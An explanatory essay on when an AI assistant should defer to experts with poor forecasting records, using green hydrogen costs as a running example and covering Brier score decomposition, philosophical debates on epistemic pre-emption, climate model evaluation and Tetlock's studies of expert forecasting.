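# When an AI assistant should defer to experts whose forecasting record is poor

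## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People ask AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, questions about the future. On many of these questions, the people who know the subject best have a poor record of predicting it. An assistant then has to decide how far to defer to them, meaning how far to let their judgement settle or shift its own because of who they are. For example, a town official who is considering hydrogen buses might ask an assistant whether green hydrogen will cost less than $2 a kilogram by 2035. Producers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity in an electrolyser. According to *Cost acceptability*, an analysis from the International Energy Agency (IEA), hydrogen without policy support has to cost less than $2 a kilogram before most industries, in most regions, can switch to it without losing money.

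Experts have already answered almost exactly this question. The US Department of Energy projected that American production costs could fall from $3–6 a kilogram to $1.50–2 by 2035, according to PE Media Network's *Some US projects will meet $1/kg target by 2031*. Taken at face value, that projection supports a narrow yes. But the field's forecasts have been much too low. In December 2024 the research firm BloombergNEF, which had predicted steep price falls, more than tripled its cost estimate for 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Green hydrogen prices will remain stubbornly high for decades* (2024).

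The assistant has five options. It can repeat the experts' figure. It can raise that figure by about as much as their earlier ones fell short. It can set the experts aside and use a baseline, a simple rule such as "costs stay where they are", which here gives the answer no. It can make its own estimate from what it has learned or can look up. Or it can decline to give a number. If it declines, the official still has to decide whether to sign the bus contract, and people misread words used in place of numbers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts an example from before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. The US joint chiefs of staff thought the chance of success was roughly 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean better odds.

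The assistant first has to make the question specific. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity at over $3 to well above $10 a kilogram, with only China reaching the low end. In the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, the cost falls by 2030 to below $2 in several regions of northern China and to $3.50 in some European locations. The answer can therefore be yes in northern China and no in the official's town. Subsidies matter as much, because the Department of Energy's figure of $1.50–2 leaves out a tax credit worth up to $3 a kilogram, more than the entire $2 threshold. A version that could be scored is "In 2035, will the unsubsidised cost of producing renewable hydrogen in the official's own region be below $2 a kilogram, in 2025 dollars?"

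### Experts, horizons and baselines

A domain expert is someone with trained, recognised knowledge of a subject, whether or not they forecast well. An engineer who has designed electrolysers for twenty years is a domain expert on hydrogen costs even if all their price forecasts were wrong. Researchers need criteria they can check, so Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, counted people as experts if they had postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. They would have preferred a test of competence, like the board exams that doctors sit, but lacked the means to run one. Such a test would still have measured knowledge rather than forecasting skill.

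A superforecaster is someone, usually a generalist, with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, won a series of tournaments that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It gave the name to the top 2% of its forecasters each year. Mellers and colleagues report that these people stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, year after year. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average.

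The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date when anyone can score it. For the hydrogen question it is about nine years, and few people have much of a record at that range. Tetlock asked forecasters some 25-year questions in 1997 and could not score the answers until 2022. An expert's record will usually come from shorter horizons than the question at hand. The horizon also changes the probability. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, an event with an independent 1% chance of happening each year has a 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, chance of happening at least once in a century.

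A baseline is a simple rule to compare a forecast with. It may be the base rate (how often events of that kind happen), "no change", or "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* used the last two as baselines when scoring a tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters predicted, among other things, the cost of hydrogen.

The choice of baseline can make the same forecaster look good or mediocre. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* argues that the baseline should be the "fallback" forecast, the one we would use if the forecaster's were unavailable, and warns that the historical average is often a poor choice. In its example, a computer model forecast temperatures for 27 European summers. On a score for forecasts of quantities, the recalibrated model did 0.079 degrees better than the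 long-run average temperature but only 0.043 degrees better than a rule that carried over part of the previous summer's temperature. Summers had been getting warmer, so the long-run average was easy to beat.

### The Brier score and its parts

Probability forecasts can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely, about 30% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018) define the two similarly in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. A forecaster can have one without the other. In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts, Collins uses the term "fence sitter" for someone who is perfectly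 calibrated but discriminates poorly.

The Brier score measures both at once. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pₜ is the probability the forecaster gave event t, and yₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, a perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

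Some papers, including those by Merkle and Hartman and by Mellers and colleagues, add the squared gaps for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every value. Under this formula, a 60% forecast of something that happens scores 0.32, but Mellers and colleagues mistakenly give 0.16 in their worked example. Anyone comparing Brier scores from two papers should check which version each used.

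The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups, so that each group k holds all the forecasts that gave the same probability Pₖ. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in the group, oₖ the number of its events that happened, and ō the base rate over all N events. Then

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

where

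- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) (oₖ/nₖ − Pₖ)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)
- discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N) (oₖ/nₖ − ō)²

Calibration error grows as the stated probabilities move away from the frequencies that followed them. Uncertainty is a property of the events, and equals the score of someone who states the base rate every time. Discrimination grows as the groups differ from one another in how often their events happened, and it brings the score down. (Many papers call the first term "reliability" and the last "resolution".)

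Siegert gives a more practical reading of the same formula. If you replace each forecast with how often the event happened after forecasts of that value, and score the set again, the score improves by exactly the calibration error. Somebody else can therefore correct a forecaster's poor calibration, given enough past forecasts. This method can't supply missing discrimination, because relabelling a forecaster's 30% forecasts does not separate the events that the forecaster grouped under 30%.

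### Ten events and four forecasters

Suppose there are ten events, of which two happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| B | 50% for all ten | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 80% for the two that happen, 30% for the other eight | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| D | 100% for two events, of which one happens; 0% for eight, of which one happens | 0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.0225 |

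A is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which events will happen. B is no better at telling them apart and also has the rate wrong. C separated the events perfectly and has the best Brier score of the four, even without correction. But C's average forecast is 40%, double the true rate, and C's calibration error is nearly as large as B's. Someone who had heard only that C "predicts twice as many of these as ever happen" would dismiss C. An assistant that dropped C for bias and used A's well-calibrated 20% instead would double its Brier score.

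Ten events are very few. Someone picking two of them at random would have a 1 in 45 chance of choosing the right pair. The standard decomposition also overstates calibration error on small samples, and Ferro and Fricker (2012) show in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that no version can be completely unbiased. Correcting C's forecasts based on these ten events would turn every 30% into 0% and every 80% into 100%, and nobody should trust the corrected forecasts.

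### Three meanings of a poor record

"The experts have a poor record" can mean that their forecasts are biased, that they are overconfident, or that they cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. The right response differs in each case.

Bias means that the forecasts run too high or too low on average. Merkle and Hartman describe a simple measure of it, the squared difference between the average forecast and the base rate. For C this is (0.40 − 0.20)² = 0.04, half of C's calibration error. The other half is timidity, meaning that C's forecasts are too close together. The remedy for bias is to shift the forecasts and keep using them. Hydrogen experts who underestimate costs everywhere but correctly rank northern China as cheaper than Europe are biased but still well worth reading.

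Overconfidence means that a forecaster's probabilities are too close to 0 or 100%. D is overconfident but not biased. D's average forecast is 20%, which is exactly the true rate, but one of the two events D gave 100% didn't happen, and one of the eight D gave 0% did. D would have scored better by forecasting the 20% base rate every time. But D could partly tell which events were more likely, so changing the 100% forecasts to 50% and the 0% forecasts to 12.5% improves the score to 0.1375, which is better than A's.

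Because B's forecasts have no discrimination, the best possible correction only turns them into A's, which are just the base rate the assistant could have looked up. Correcting the forecasts of an expert who gives a 60% chance to every hydrogen cost target, whether or not the industry later meets it, would also yield only the base rate. The assistant should therefore use the base rate on that question, however impressive the expert's credentials.

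We cannot distinguish these cases by Brier score alone, and scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Where events happen 2% of the time, always forecasting 2% scores 0.0196, so an expert who scores 0.05 has done worse than the base rate, even though 0.05 looks much better than A's 0.16. A famous miss is even weaker evidence than a Brier score. BloombergNEF's revision suggests that its earlier estimates were biased, but it is no evidence either way on whether the firm's analysts can tell the cheap regions from the expensive ones.

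### Why the question is sharper for an assistant

A town official who trusts the wrong hydrogen expert makes one bad purchase. But an AI assistant gives roughly the same answer to every official who asks, so if it passes on a figure that is too low, many towns may plan around it at once. If the officials had each consulted someone different, some would have erred high and some low, and their mistakes would have partly cancelled out.

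The assistant's own estimate is also less independent than it looks, because much of what a language model has learned about hydrogen comes from the experts' reports and press coverage of them, including forecasts that their authors have since revised. When the assistant's number agrees with the experts', the assistant may be repeating their forecasts, so the agreement should not count as a second opinion.

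The user may not see how the assistant arrived at its figure. "About 35%" looks the same whether it comes from a government projection, a corrected projection, a no-change rule or the model's guess. The official might know to discount a figure from a department that was promoting hydrogen at the time, but can do so only if the answer names the department.

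## Which expert claims to defer on, and what deferring means

A hydrogen expert whose price forecasts have all failed may still know better than anyone what hydrogen costs today. Most expert statements about the future mix four kinds of claim, and an assistant should separate them before deciding how far to defer.

| Kind of claim | Hydrogen example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Renewable hydrogen cost between $3 and well over $10 a kilogram in 2025 | Look at producers' costs now |
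| Causal mechanism | Cheaper electricity makes cheaper hydrogen, because an electrolyser uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram | Measure it |
| Conditional claim | If power falls to 2 cents a kilowatt-hour and electrolysers halve in price, hydrogen will cost less than $2 | Wait for the condition to come true, or put the real inputs in afterwards |
| Outright forecast | Hydrogen in the official's region will cost less than $2 in 2035 | Wait until 2035 |

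The town official can work out from the 50 kilowatt-hours that each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about 50 cents to the cost of a kilogram of hydrogen. At 4 cents, the electricity alone uses up the entire $2. An engineer can get this right and still have a dreadful record on prices, because the price in 2035 also depends on interest rates, subsidies and how many electrolysers manufacturers sell in the meantime. Engineers have no special knowledge of those.

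Experts also get much more practice at judging the present. Grawitch, in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail*, argues that expertise grows where patterns recur and feedback comes quickly. A veteran firefighter can tell where a fire is about to move, and a physician can foresee likely complications. Over long horizons, experts lose the familiar cues and have to extrapolate. The engineer can read an electricity meter every day but can't check a forecast of the 2035 price until that year.

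A poor record on outright forecasts is therefore weak evidence against an expert's facts and mechanisms, though it does count against a mechanism that caused the failures. One way to check is to rerun an old forecast with the actual power prices and subsidies in place of the expert's guesses, and see whether the error goes away.

Conditional claims need more care, because some of them are forecasts. "If power costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to make a kilogram of hydrogen will cost $1" is arithmetic. But "If subsidies end, developers will cancel half their projects" is a prediction about how companies will behave, and it deserves about as much trust as the expert's other predictions about companies.

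Splitting the claims lets the assistant take some numbers from the expert and others from elsewhere. Let H be "hydrogen costs less than $2 in 2035" and C be "power in the region falls to 2 cents". Then

P(H) = P(H | C) × P(C) + P(H | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose engineers put the chance of H at 60% if power gets that cheap and at 5% if it doesn't, and they think cheap power is 80% likely. Their overall forecast is then 49%. An assistant might accept both conditional figures but put the chance of cheap power at 30%, because that is how often power has become that cheap in comparable regions. Its forecast would be 21.5%. It would be deferring to the engineers about hydrogen and disagreeing with them only about electricity prices.

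### Opinions, tested models and the climate dispute

Some outright forecasts deserve more trust than others because they come from tested models. Critics of experts often deny that such testing matters. The clearest example is an attack on the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

In *Global Warming* (2007), Green and Armstrong, who both study forecasting methods, described the report's temperature forecasts as "the opinions of scientists transformed by mathematics". They began from the principle that experts' unaided forecasts "have no value", whether in words, spreadsheets or mathematical models. By "unaided" they meant made without established forecasting principles. They concluded that claims of future warming were no more credible than claims of future cooling, and that under such uncertainty forecasters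 should lean towards "no change". *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) repeats the central charge that climate modellers write code to represent scientists' judgements.

Green and Armstrong's evidence was an audit based on a checklist of 140 forecasting principles. They judged 127 relevant to the report's chapter on models, found enough information to rate 89, and counted violations of 72. They rated the forecasting procedures but did not score the forecasts against later temperatures. They were also the only raters and had helped to develop the audit software. Nobody had yet accepted their invitation to repeat the audit.

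RealClimate, a blog by working climate scientists, replied that IPCC projections had already been more accurate than a forecast of no change. It also disputed the claim that the models were untested. Modellers tune them mainly to the present-day climate and then test them on other conditions, such as the last ice age. Modellers had also forecast the effects of the 1991 Pinatubo eruption. If the models were only opinions written in code, there would be no particular reason to expect them to pass such tests.

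Better evidence came later, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures measured after each was published. Ten matched the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool. The team also computed a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 and the lowest was 0.19, so every projection did better than "no change", the baseline Green and Armstrong preferred. One of the evaluators, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced several of the projections, but the team published its code and data so that anyone can check the results.

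A temperature projection combines physics with a guess about future forcing, meaning greenhouse gases and other outside influences on the climate. Forcing depends on how people behave, which climate scientists have no special ability to foresee. Hausfather and colleagues then separated the two, as an assistant would want to do for hydrogen. When they compared the warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations instead of ten. The most famous projection, published by James Hansen and colleagues in 1988, had three scenarios, and the one Hansen's team thought most plausible overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Much of the excess came from overestimating future methane and halocarbons, and once Hausfather's team allowed for forcing, the projection was consistent with observations. Someone who had looked only at the 54% would have concluded that Hansen's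 physics was wrong.

The climate models' record has flaws. *Comparing climate models with observations* (Hausfather, Skeptical Science, December 2025) says the models behind the 2007 report were almost exactly right about warming since 1970 but predicted too little warming for recent decades. The newest models show warming about 23% too fast since 1970 but do better on recent years. *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* (Aris, August 2026) describes research finding that the models scientists had set aside as too hot were the accurate ones. These disputes are about how fast the world is warming, and nobody in them defends "no change".

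Green and Armstrong had a fair reason to treat the IPCC's claims as forecasts, although the IPCC's defenders called them projections, which hold only under a given scenario. Green and Armstrong counted 37 uses of "forecast" and its derivatives in the chapter they audited, and 90 of "predict". Most of the experts who answered their survey had also named the IPCC report as the most credible source of temperature forecasts. If even specialists treat a conditional claim as a forecast, an assistant should state the condition whenever it repeats such a claim.

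Their main complaint also fits energy forecasting better than climate forecasting. They cite Keepin and Wynne, who in 1984 examined a widely acclaimed set of global energy projections and called them "highly unstable and based on informal guesswork". A hydrogen cost model has solid physics in it, but its price for 2035 depends heavily on how quickly the modeller assumes electrolysers will get cheaper. The assistant should ask whether anyone has compared the model's earlier outputs with costs its builders had not yet seen. If nobody has, the assistant should treat the model's price as an opinion.

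### Adopting an expert's view whole

Philosophers disagree about what deferring requires once the assistant has found a claim on which it should defer to the expert. Some hold that you should adopt the expert's view and stop using your own reasons. Others treat the expert's view as evidence, perhaps very strong, which you weigh together with everything else you know.

The idea of adopting a view whole comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Raz argued that an authority's directive should replace, or "pre-empt", your own reasons about what to do, because you will act better by following it than by working things out yourself. In the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption to belief. Zagzebski held that when you learn what an authority believes, that fact replaces your other reasons instead of being added to them.

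The main argument for deferring is based on track records. Suppose an expert is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions about whether hydrogen projects will go ahead, which is a poor record, and an official is right on 55%. Assume that yes and no are equally common and that the two make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 49% of the questions, with only the expert right on 27% and only the official right on 22%. If the official always follows the expert, the official is right 60% of the time. If the official sides with their own opinion in half of the disagreements, accuracy drops to 57.5%. However carefully the official chooses when to dissent, dissenting lowers accuracy unless the official can pick out the cases where the expert is wrong.

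This argument holds even if the expert is not good, because it requires only that 60 be more than 55. Zagzebski also starts from a comparison. As McMyler describes it in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, I trust the way someone else gets a belief more than the way I would get it myself. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defines an expert by the same kind of comparison. Someone is an expert relative to you in a domain if they judge more reliably than you do when they use that domain's methods. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return far better than you can, but is no better than you at seeing that the comet is there once it appears.

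Grundmann adds that we would want people to meet some minimum standard before we call them experts. We don't call a philosophy student with a low C average an expert, even relative to one with a low D. That is a reasonable point about the word, but the D student would still do better by copying the C student's answers.

A poor forecasting record therefore does not by itself justify ignoring these experts. The assistant also has to consider what it would use in their place. If a simple rule, such as "projects without a signed buyer don't get built", is right on 65% of the questions, the expert's track record is a reason to use the rule instead. The expert still forecasts better than the official, but the official's unaided opinion is no longer the best alternative to the expert.

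### Weighing it as evidence

Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people helpless when an authority says something absurd, as when a trusted pastor teaches that women are morally inferior to men. Zagzebski had already considered a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. If the doctor's word replaces all your own reasons, you have no reason left to reject the instruction. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Lackey argues against any general policy, whether always replacing our reasons with an authority's or always adding the two together.

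Grundmann replies that pre-emption covers only reasons that belong to the expert's own domain. You can still use your general knowledge, which is enough to reject some absurd claims. But you should accept others, because true statements can seem absurd to a layperson. For example, most people expect that adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would leave almost no gap between rope and ground, but the gap would be 1.9 metres all the way round.

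The restriction matters for forecasts because an expert's forecasting record is evidence about the expert, and people can read it without knowing anything about electrolysers. Even someone who accepts pre-emption can therefore use the record to decide whether the expert is an authority on a particular kind of claim.

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, give a narrower argument for pre-emption that explains when it should apply. Learning what an authority believes normally gives you reason to think that the authority has already evaluated your evidence, and has done it better than you. Your own evaluation of that evidence then no longer counts. Grundmann compares this to seeing objects that look red on a table and learning that the lamp above them is red. You can no longer judge their colour by how they look, though they may still be red.

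The assistant can therefore check whether the expert has seen the evidence. If the official worries about hydrogen costs because of a newspaper article on electrolyser prices, the expert has almost certainly accounted for those prices, and the official shouldn't count the worry again. But if the official knows that the town's own hydroelectric plant will sell power at 1.5 cents, a national cost projection won't include that. The official's reason still counts, and here it may matter more than the projection.

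Pre-emption works less well for probabilities, and forecasts are usually probabilities. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that the doctrine gives especially bad results when you and the authority already agree, or lean the same way with different degrees of confidence. In the earlier example, the expert and the official are right 65% of the time when they agree, and the expert is right 55% of the time when they disagree. An official who states those two probabilities will have a Brier score of 0.238, while one who always copies the expert's 60% will score 0.240. The official's own opinion carries a little information, even though the official should never favor it over the expert's when the two disagree. The gain is tiny here, and it disappears if the official's opinion came from the expert's own reports, as an assistant's often does.

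Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, go further and argue that pre-emption is false if we add reasonable assumptions about reliability to its formal version. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a more restricted thesis, that one may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. For forecasting, weighing the expert's opinion against the assistant's own is the safer general rule. When the assistant has nothing to add, it can give its own opinion no weight, which gives the same result as pre-emption.

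### What it means to treat someone as an expert

The philosopher Adam Elga gave the idea of full deference a mathematical form in 2007. You treat someone as an expert about an event H if, for every probability x,

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

Deferring to an expert means that when you learn the expert says 70%, you move to 70%, whatever you thought before. This amounts to expecting the expert to be calibrated, given everything else you know.

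A forecaster can fail Elga's condition and still be the best source available. Forecaster C, from the earlier table of ten events, gave 80% to the two events that happened and 30% to the eight that didn't. Someone who had seen this pattern hold over many more forecasts could interpret 30% from C as "almost certainly not". They would rely heavily on C's forecasts but almost never accept the numbers as given. Forecaster A, who said 20% every time, meets the condition as long as you know nothing else about the events, but is useless for telling them apart. An assistant can therefore use Elga's condition to decide whether to copy a forecast unchanged, but a source that fails it may still be useful once its forecasts are corrected.

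Elga also described a weaker kind of deference, for when you know something the adviser doesn't. You adopt the probability the adviser would assign if they took your extra information into account. The official with cheap hydroelectric power should ask what the engineers would say about hydrogen made with power at 1.5 cents. That turns an outright forecast back into a conditional claim, which the engineers are better placed to judge.

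### Modesty, and when to distrust a whole field

An assistant usually faces a whole field rather than one expert, and has to decide whether to disagree with the consensus. Epistemic modesty is the view that it almost never should. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, defends a strong version. He thinks your probability should follow an idealised consensus of the relevant experts, and that you should give your own impression of the arguments no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed.

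Lewis judges expertise in prediction by accuracy rather than credentials, so if superforecasters have a better record than higher-status intelligence analysts, the modest choice, in this sense, is to follow the superforecasters. Choosing which group to defer to is difficult. Most theologians believe in God and most philosophers don't, but philosophers of religion, who have studied the question most, mostly do. Lewis concedes that people can adjust who counts as an expert until they get the answer they wanted. Critics add that if everyone reports the consensus as their own view, later readers will mistake the repetition for independent support.

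Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues instead that you can often judge whether a field's incentives would have corrected a mistake, even if you know less about the subject than its members do. If a large company's share price were obviously too low, traders would make money by buying shares until the price rose, so an amateur should not expect to outguess the market. But Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight. There, the bank's officials didn't lose money by being wrong, and outsiders who spotted the error had no way to profit by fixing it.

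Hydrogen cost forecasts seem more like the Bank of Japan's forecasts than like share prices. There is no deep market in the 2035 cost of hydrogen, and an analyst whose forecast turns out wrong will probably have changed jobs by then. Producers and the government departments that promote hydrogen benefit from low estimates now. These incentives suggest that forecasts will tend to be too low, as the field's past forecasts were.

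But it is easy to claim that bad incentives have distorted a field's forecasts, so the assistant should treat such incentives as a reason to check the field's record. If the record shows no error in the expected direction, the claim should carry little weight. Green and Armstrong made such a claim about climate science. They listed "Make sure forecasts are independent of politics" among the principles the IPCC had clearly violated, and cited an account in which non-scientists with policy objectives directed its work. If such pressure had inflated the forecasts, the models in the IPCC's 2007 report should have run too hot; as Skeptical Science describes, their main error in recent decades was to run too cool.

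### Experts on the subject or experts on forecasting?

In a 2014 review of how well people forecast, Vipul Naik asked who should count as an expert. Naik liked to start from the majority view among experts and adjust it after further study. But domain experts and forecasting specialists may each know little about the other's field. Some forecasting specialists, including Green and Armstrong, argue that domain experts who ignore good forecasting practice have no advantage over anyone else.

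Naik also doubted the common assumption that political controversy makes a field's forecasts worse. Controversy can suppress evidence, but it can also create rival camps that each look for evidence, which is better than an accepted opinion that nobody examines. In many fields, people rarely make or record forecasts. Experts there may have no shared bias to correct, because their forecasts depend so little on what they know.

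Domain experts forecast global temperature clearly better than the forecasting specialists, who predicted "no change", because the domain experts had a tested physical model. That result doesn't support deferring to a domain expert who has only an opinion. On the hydrogen question, the assistant can split its deference. It should rely on engineers for today's costs, how an electrolyser behaves, and what hydrogen would cost at a given power price. It should rely on whichever source has the best record, which may well be a generalist or a base rate, for the chance that power gets that cheap or that a subsidy survives the next election. The generalist will still need the engineers to say which conditions matter. Someone who knows nothing about electrolysers might not think to ask how many hours a year the machine will run, and one that sits idle for much of the year makes expensive hydrogen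 even when electricity is nearly free.

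## How well experts forecast politics, economics and social change

The official's hydrogen question depends partly on whether a subsidy survives the next election and on where interest rates go. Experts regularly make political and economic forecasts like these. Researchers have been scoring them since the 1980s and have found that simple rules often beat the experts. This finding is better supported than the popular summary that experts predict no better than chance. An assistant that believed that summary would miss this finding and ignore some experts who deserve a hearing.

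### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

Much of the experts' bad reputation comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts that 284 experts had made over almost 20 years. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, experts forecast whether a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it, and whether GDP would grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or by something in between.

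Tetlock found that experts forecast slightly better than a rule that gives each of three possible outcomes an equal chance, and much better than Berkeley undergraduates. But they did worse than a rule that predicts the recent past will continue, and far worse than statistical models that work from past data. Experts did about as well outside their own field as inside it, and extra years of experience made no difference.

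As the story spread, "slightly better than a chimp" became "no better than a chimp". Michael Gove, the British politician who said during the Brexit campaign that the country had had enough of experts, cited the book as grounds for doubting them. Tetlock and colleagues have since written that the study showed specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but did not show that experts were no better than dart-throwing chimps. The study also had no data on forecasts more than five years ahead, so it did not show that such forecasting is futile.

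Forecasts by the best of Tetlock's experts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, according to Mandel and Barnes (2014) in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. That isn't much, but it means their probabilities contained some information about what would happen, which a chimp's random guesses would not.

The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's radio show, that events the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. An assistant could correct for this by reading such an expert's 90% as 70%. That would improve the expert's score, but we don't know whether it would have made the experts score better than the rule that the recent past continues. On a question where that rule applies, such as next year's GDP growth, the assistant should start from the rule.

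### Which questions, and which experts

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had chosen the wrong questions to judge experts in general. To keep the participants' goodwill, Tetlock had left out questions they would find dumb, which are the ones their field already agrees on. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, but that the study is not evidence against their core findings.

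Tetlock left out easy questions. Including them would have widened the experts' lead over the chimp benchmark, which assigns a one-in-three chance even to absurd outcomes. It would have helped them less against extrapolation, because predicting that things will carry on as they are also gets most easy questions right. Still, users ask an assistant plenty of questions that Tetlock would have excluded. For example, economists largely agree that a country could not print enough money to pay off its debts without causing inflation, and their record on disputed forecasts is no reason to doubt them on this.

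The better forecasters did think differently from the worse ones. Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs, because they know one big thing and apply it everywhere. He called others foxes, because they know many small things and combine evidence that doesn't fit together neatly. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them, revising their beliefs by 59% of the amount required by probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

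An assistant that searches the news for expert opinion is likely to find too many hedgehogs. Tetlock says that broadcasters prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia to one who explains why the status quo will probably hold. The experts whom broadcasters and editors choose are probably worse forecasters than their colleagues.

According to Collins, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Hedgehogs hold opposite big ideas, so their worst mistakes partly cancel out. An assistant that can find only confident experts should therefore average the forecasts of several from rival schools.

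Asking experts for detailed scenarios can make their forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some of them whether Canada would break up, first as a simple question and then as a set of branching scenarios with separatist victories, referendums and economic downturns. On the simple question, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. With the scenarios, the total averaged 158% across the group and 209% among the foxes. After the foxes scaled their numbers back to 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. The assistant should therefore get the overall probability first and use scenarios to explain it.

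### Forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups of forecasters a few much longer-range questions, and he and colleagues scored the answers in 2022. Some questions were about whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Others, asked only in 1997, were about whether borders would move or regions would secede. The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three horizons.

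| Questions | Specialists | Non-specialists | Always the true base rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The specialists clearly did better on nuclear proliferation. Almost all of their advantage came from discrimination, which was twice as high as the non-specialists' (0.046 against 0.023), while calibration error was tiny in both groups. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists.

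On borders, the non-specialists' small lead could easily be chance. But both groups beat the base rate, even though that baseline used the true frequency of border changes, which nobody could have known in 1997. So well-educated people could forecast borders to some extent, and specialist knowledge didn't improve their forecasts. An assistant that read only "specialists had no advantage" might wrongly conclude that nobody could forecast borders.

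Tetlock and colleagues think the state of the underlying science explains this. Building a bomb requires centrifuges or reactors, and engineers understand those far better than political scientists understand secession. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answering four questions might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could make it give up the programme. If so, an assistant could ask the specialists which questions matter and then look up the current answers.

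These findings rest on very little data. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, of whom 11 specialised in proliferation and nine in borders. Only three countries changed nuclear status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so they had to round a 3% risk down to zero. The researchers had also picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The study shows that long-range skill is possible on some subjects, but not how common it is.

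The record also covers only one run of history. The proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear war by 2022 at 11% on average, and the non-specialists put it at 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, they would have scored worse and would now have a poor record, despite having the same knowledge.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

The Good Judgment Project, which discovered the superforecasters, was much larger, with more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). The project led to a second popular claim about experts, that the best amateurs had beaten professional intelligence analysts by 30%.

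In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review for the Washington think tank IFP, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced that figure to an unsourced leak to the *Washington Post*. The leak was based on an unpublished study that did report a gap of 35%, but its researchers had combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than they used for the analysts' forecasts. When Leech and Yagudin looked for a fair comparison, they found a gap of 10%, which was not statistically significant. Yagudin helps to run a group of professional forecasters, so neither of them had an obvious motive to play down the amateurs' advantage.

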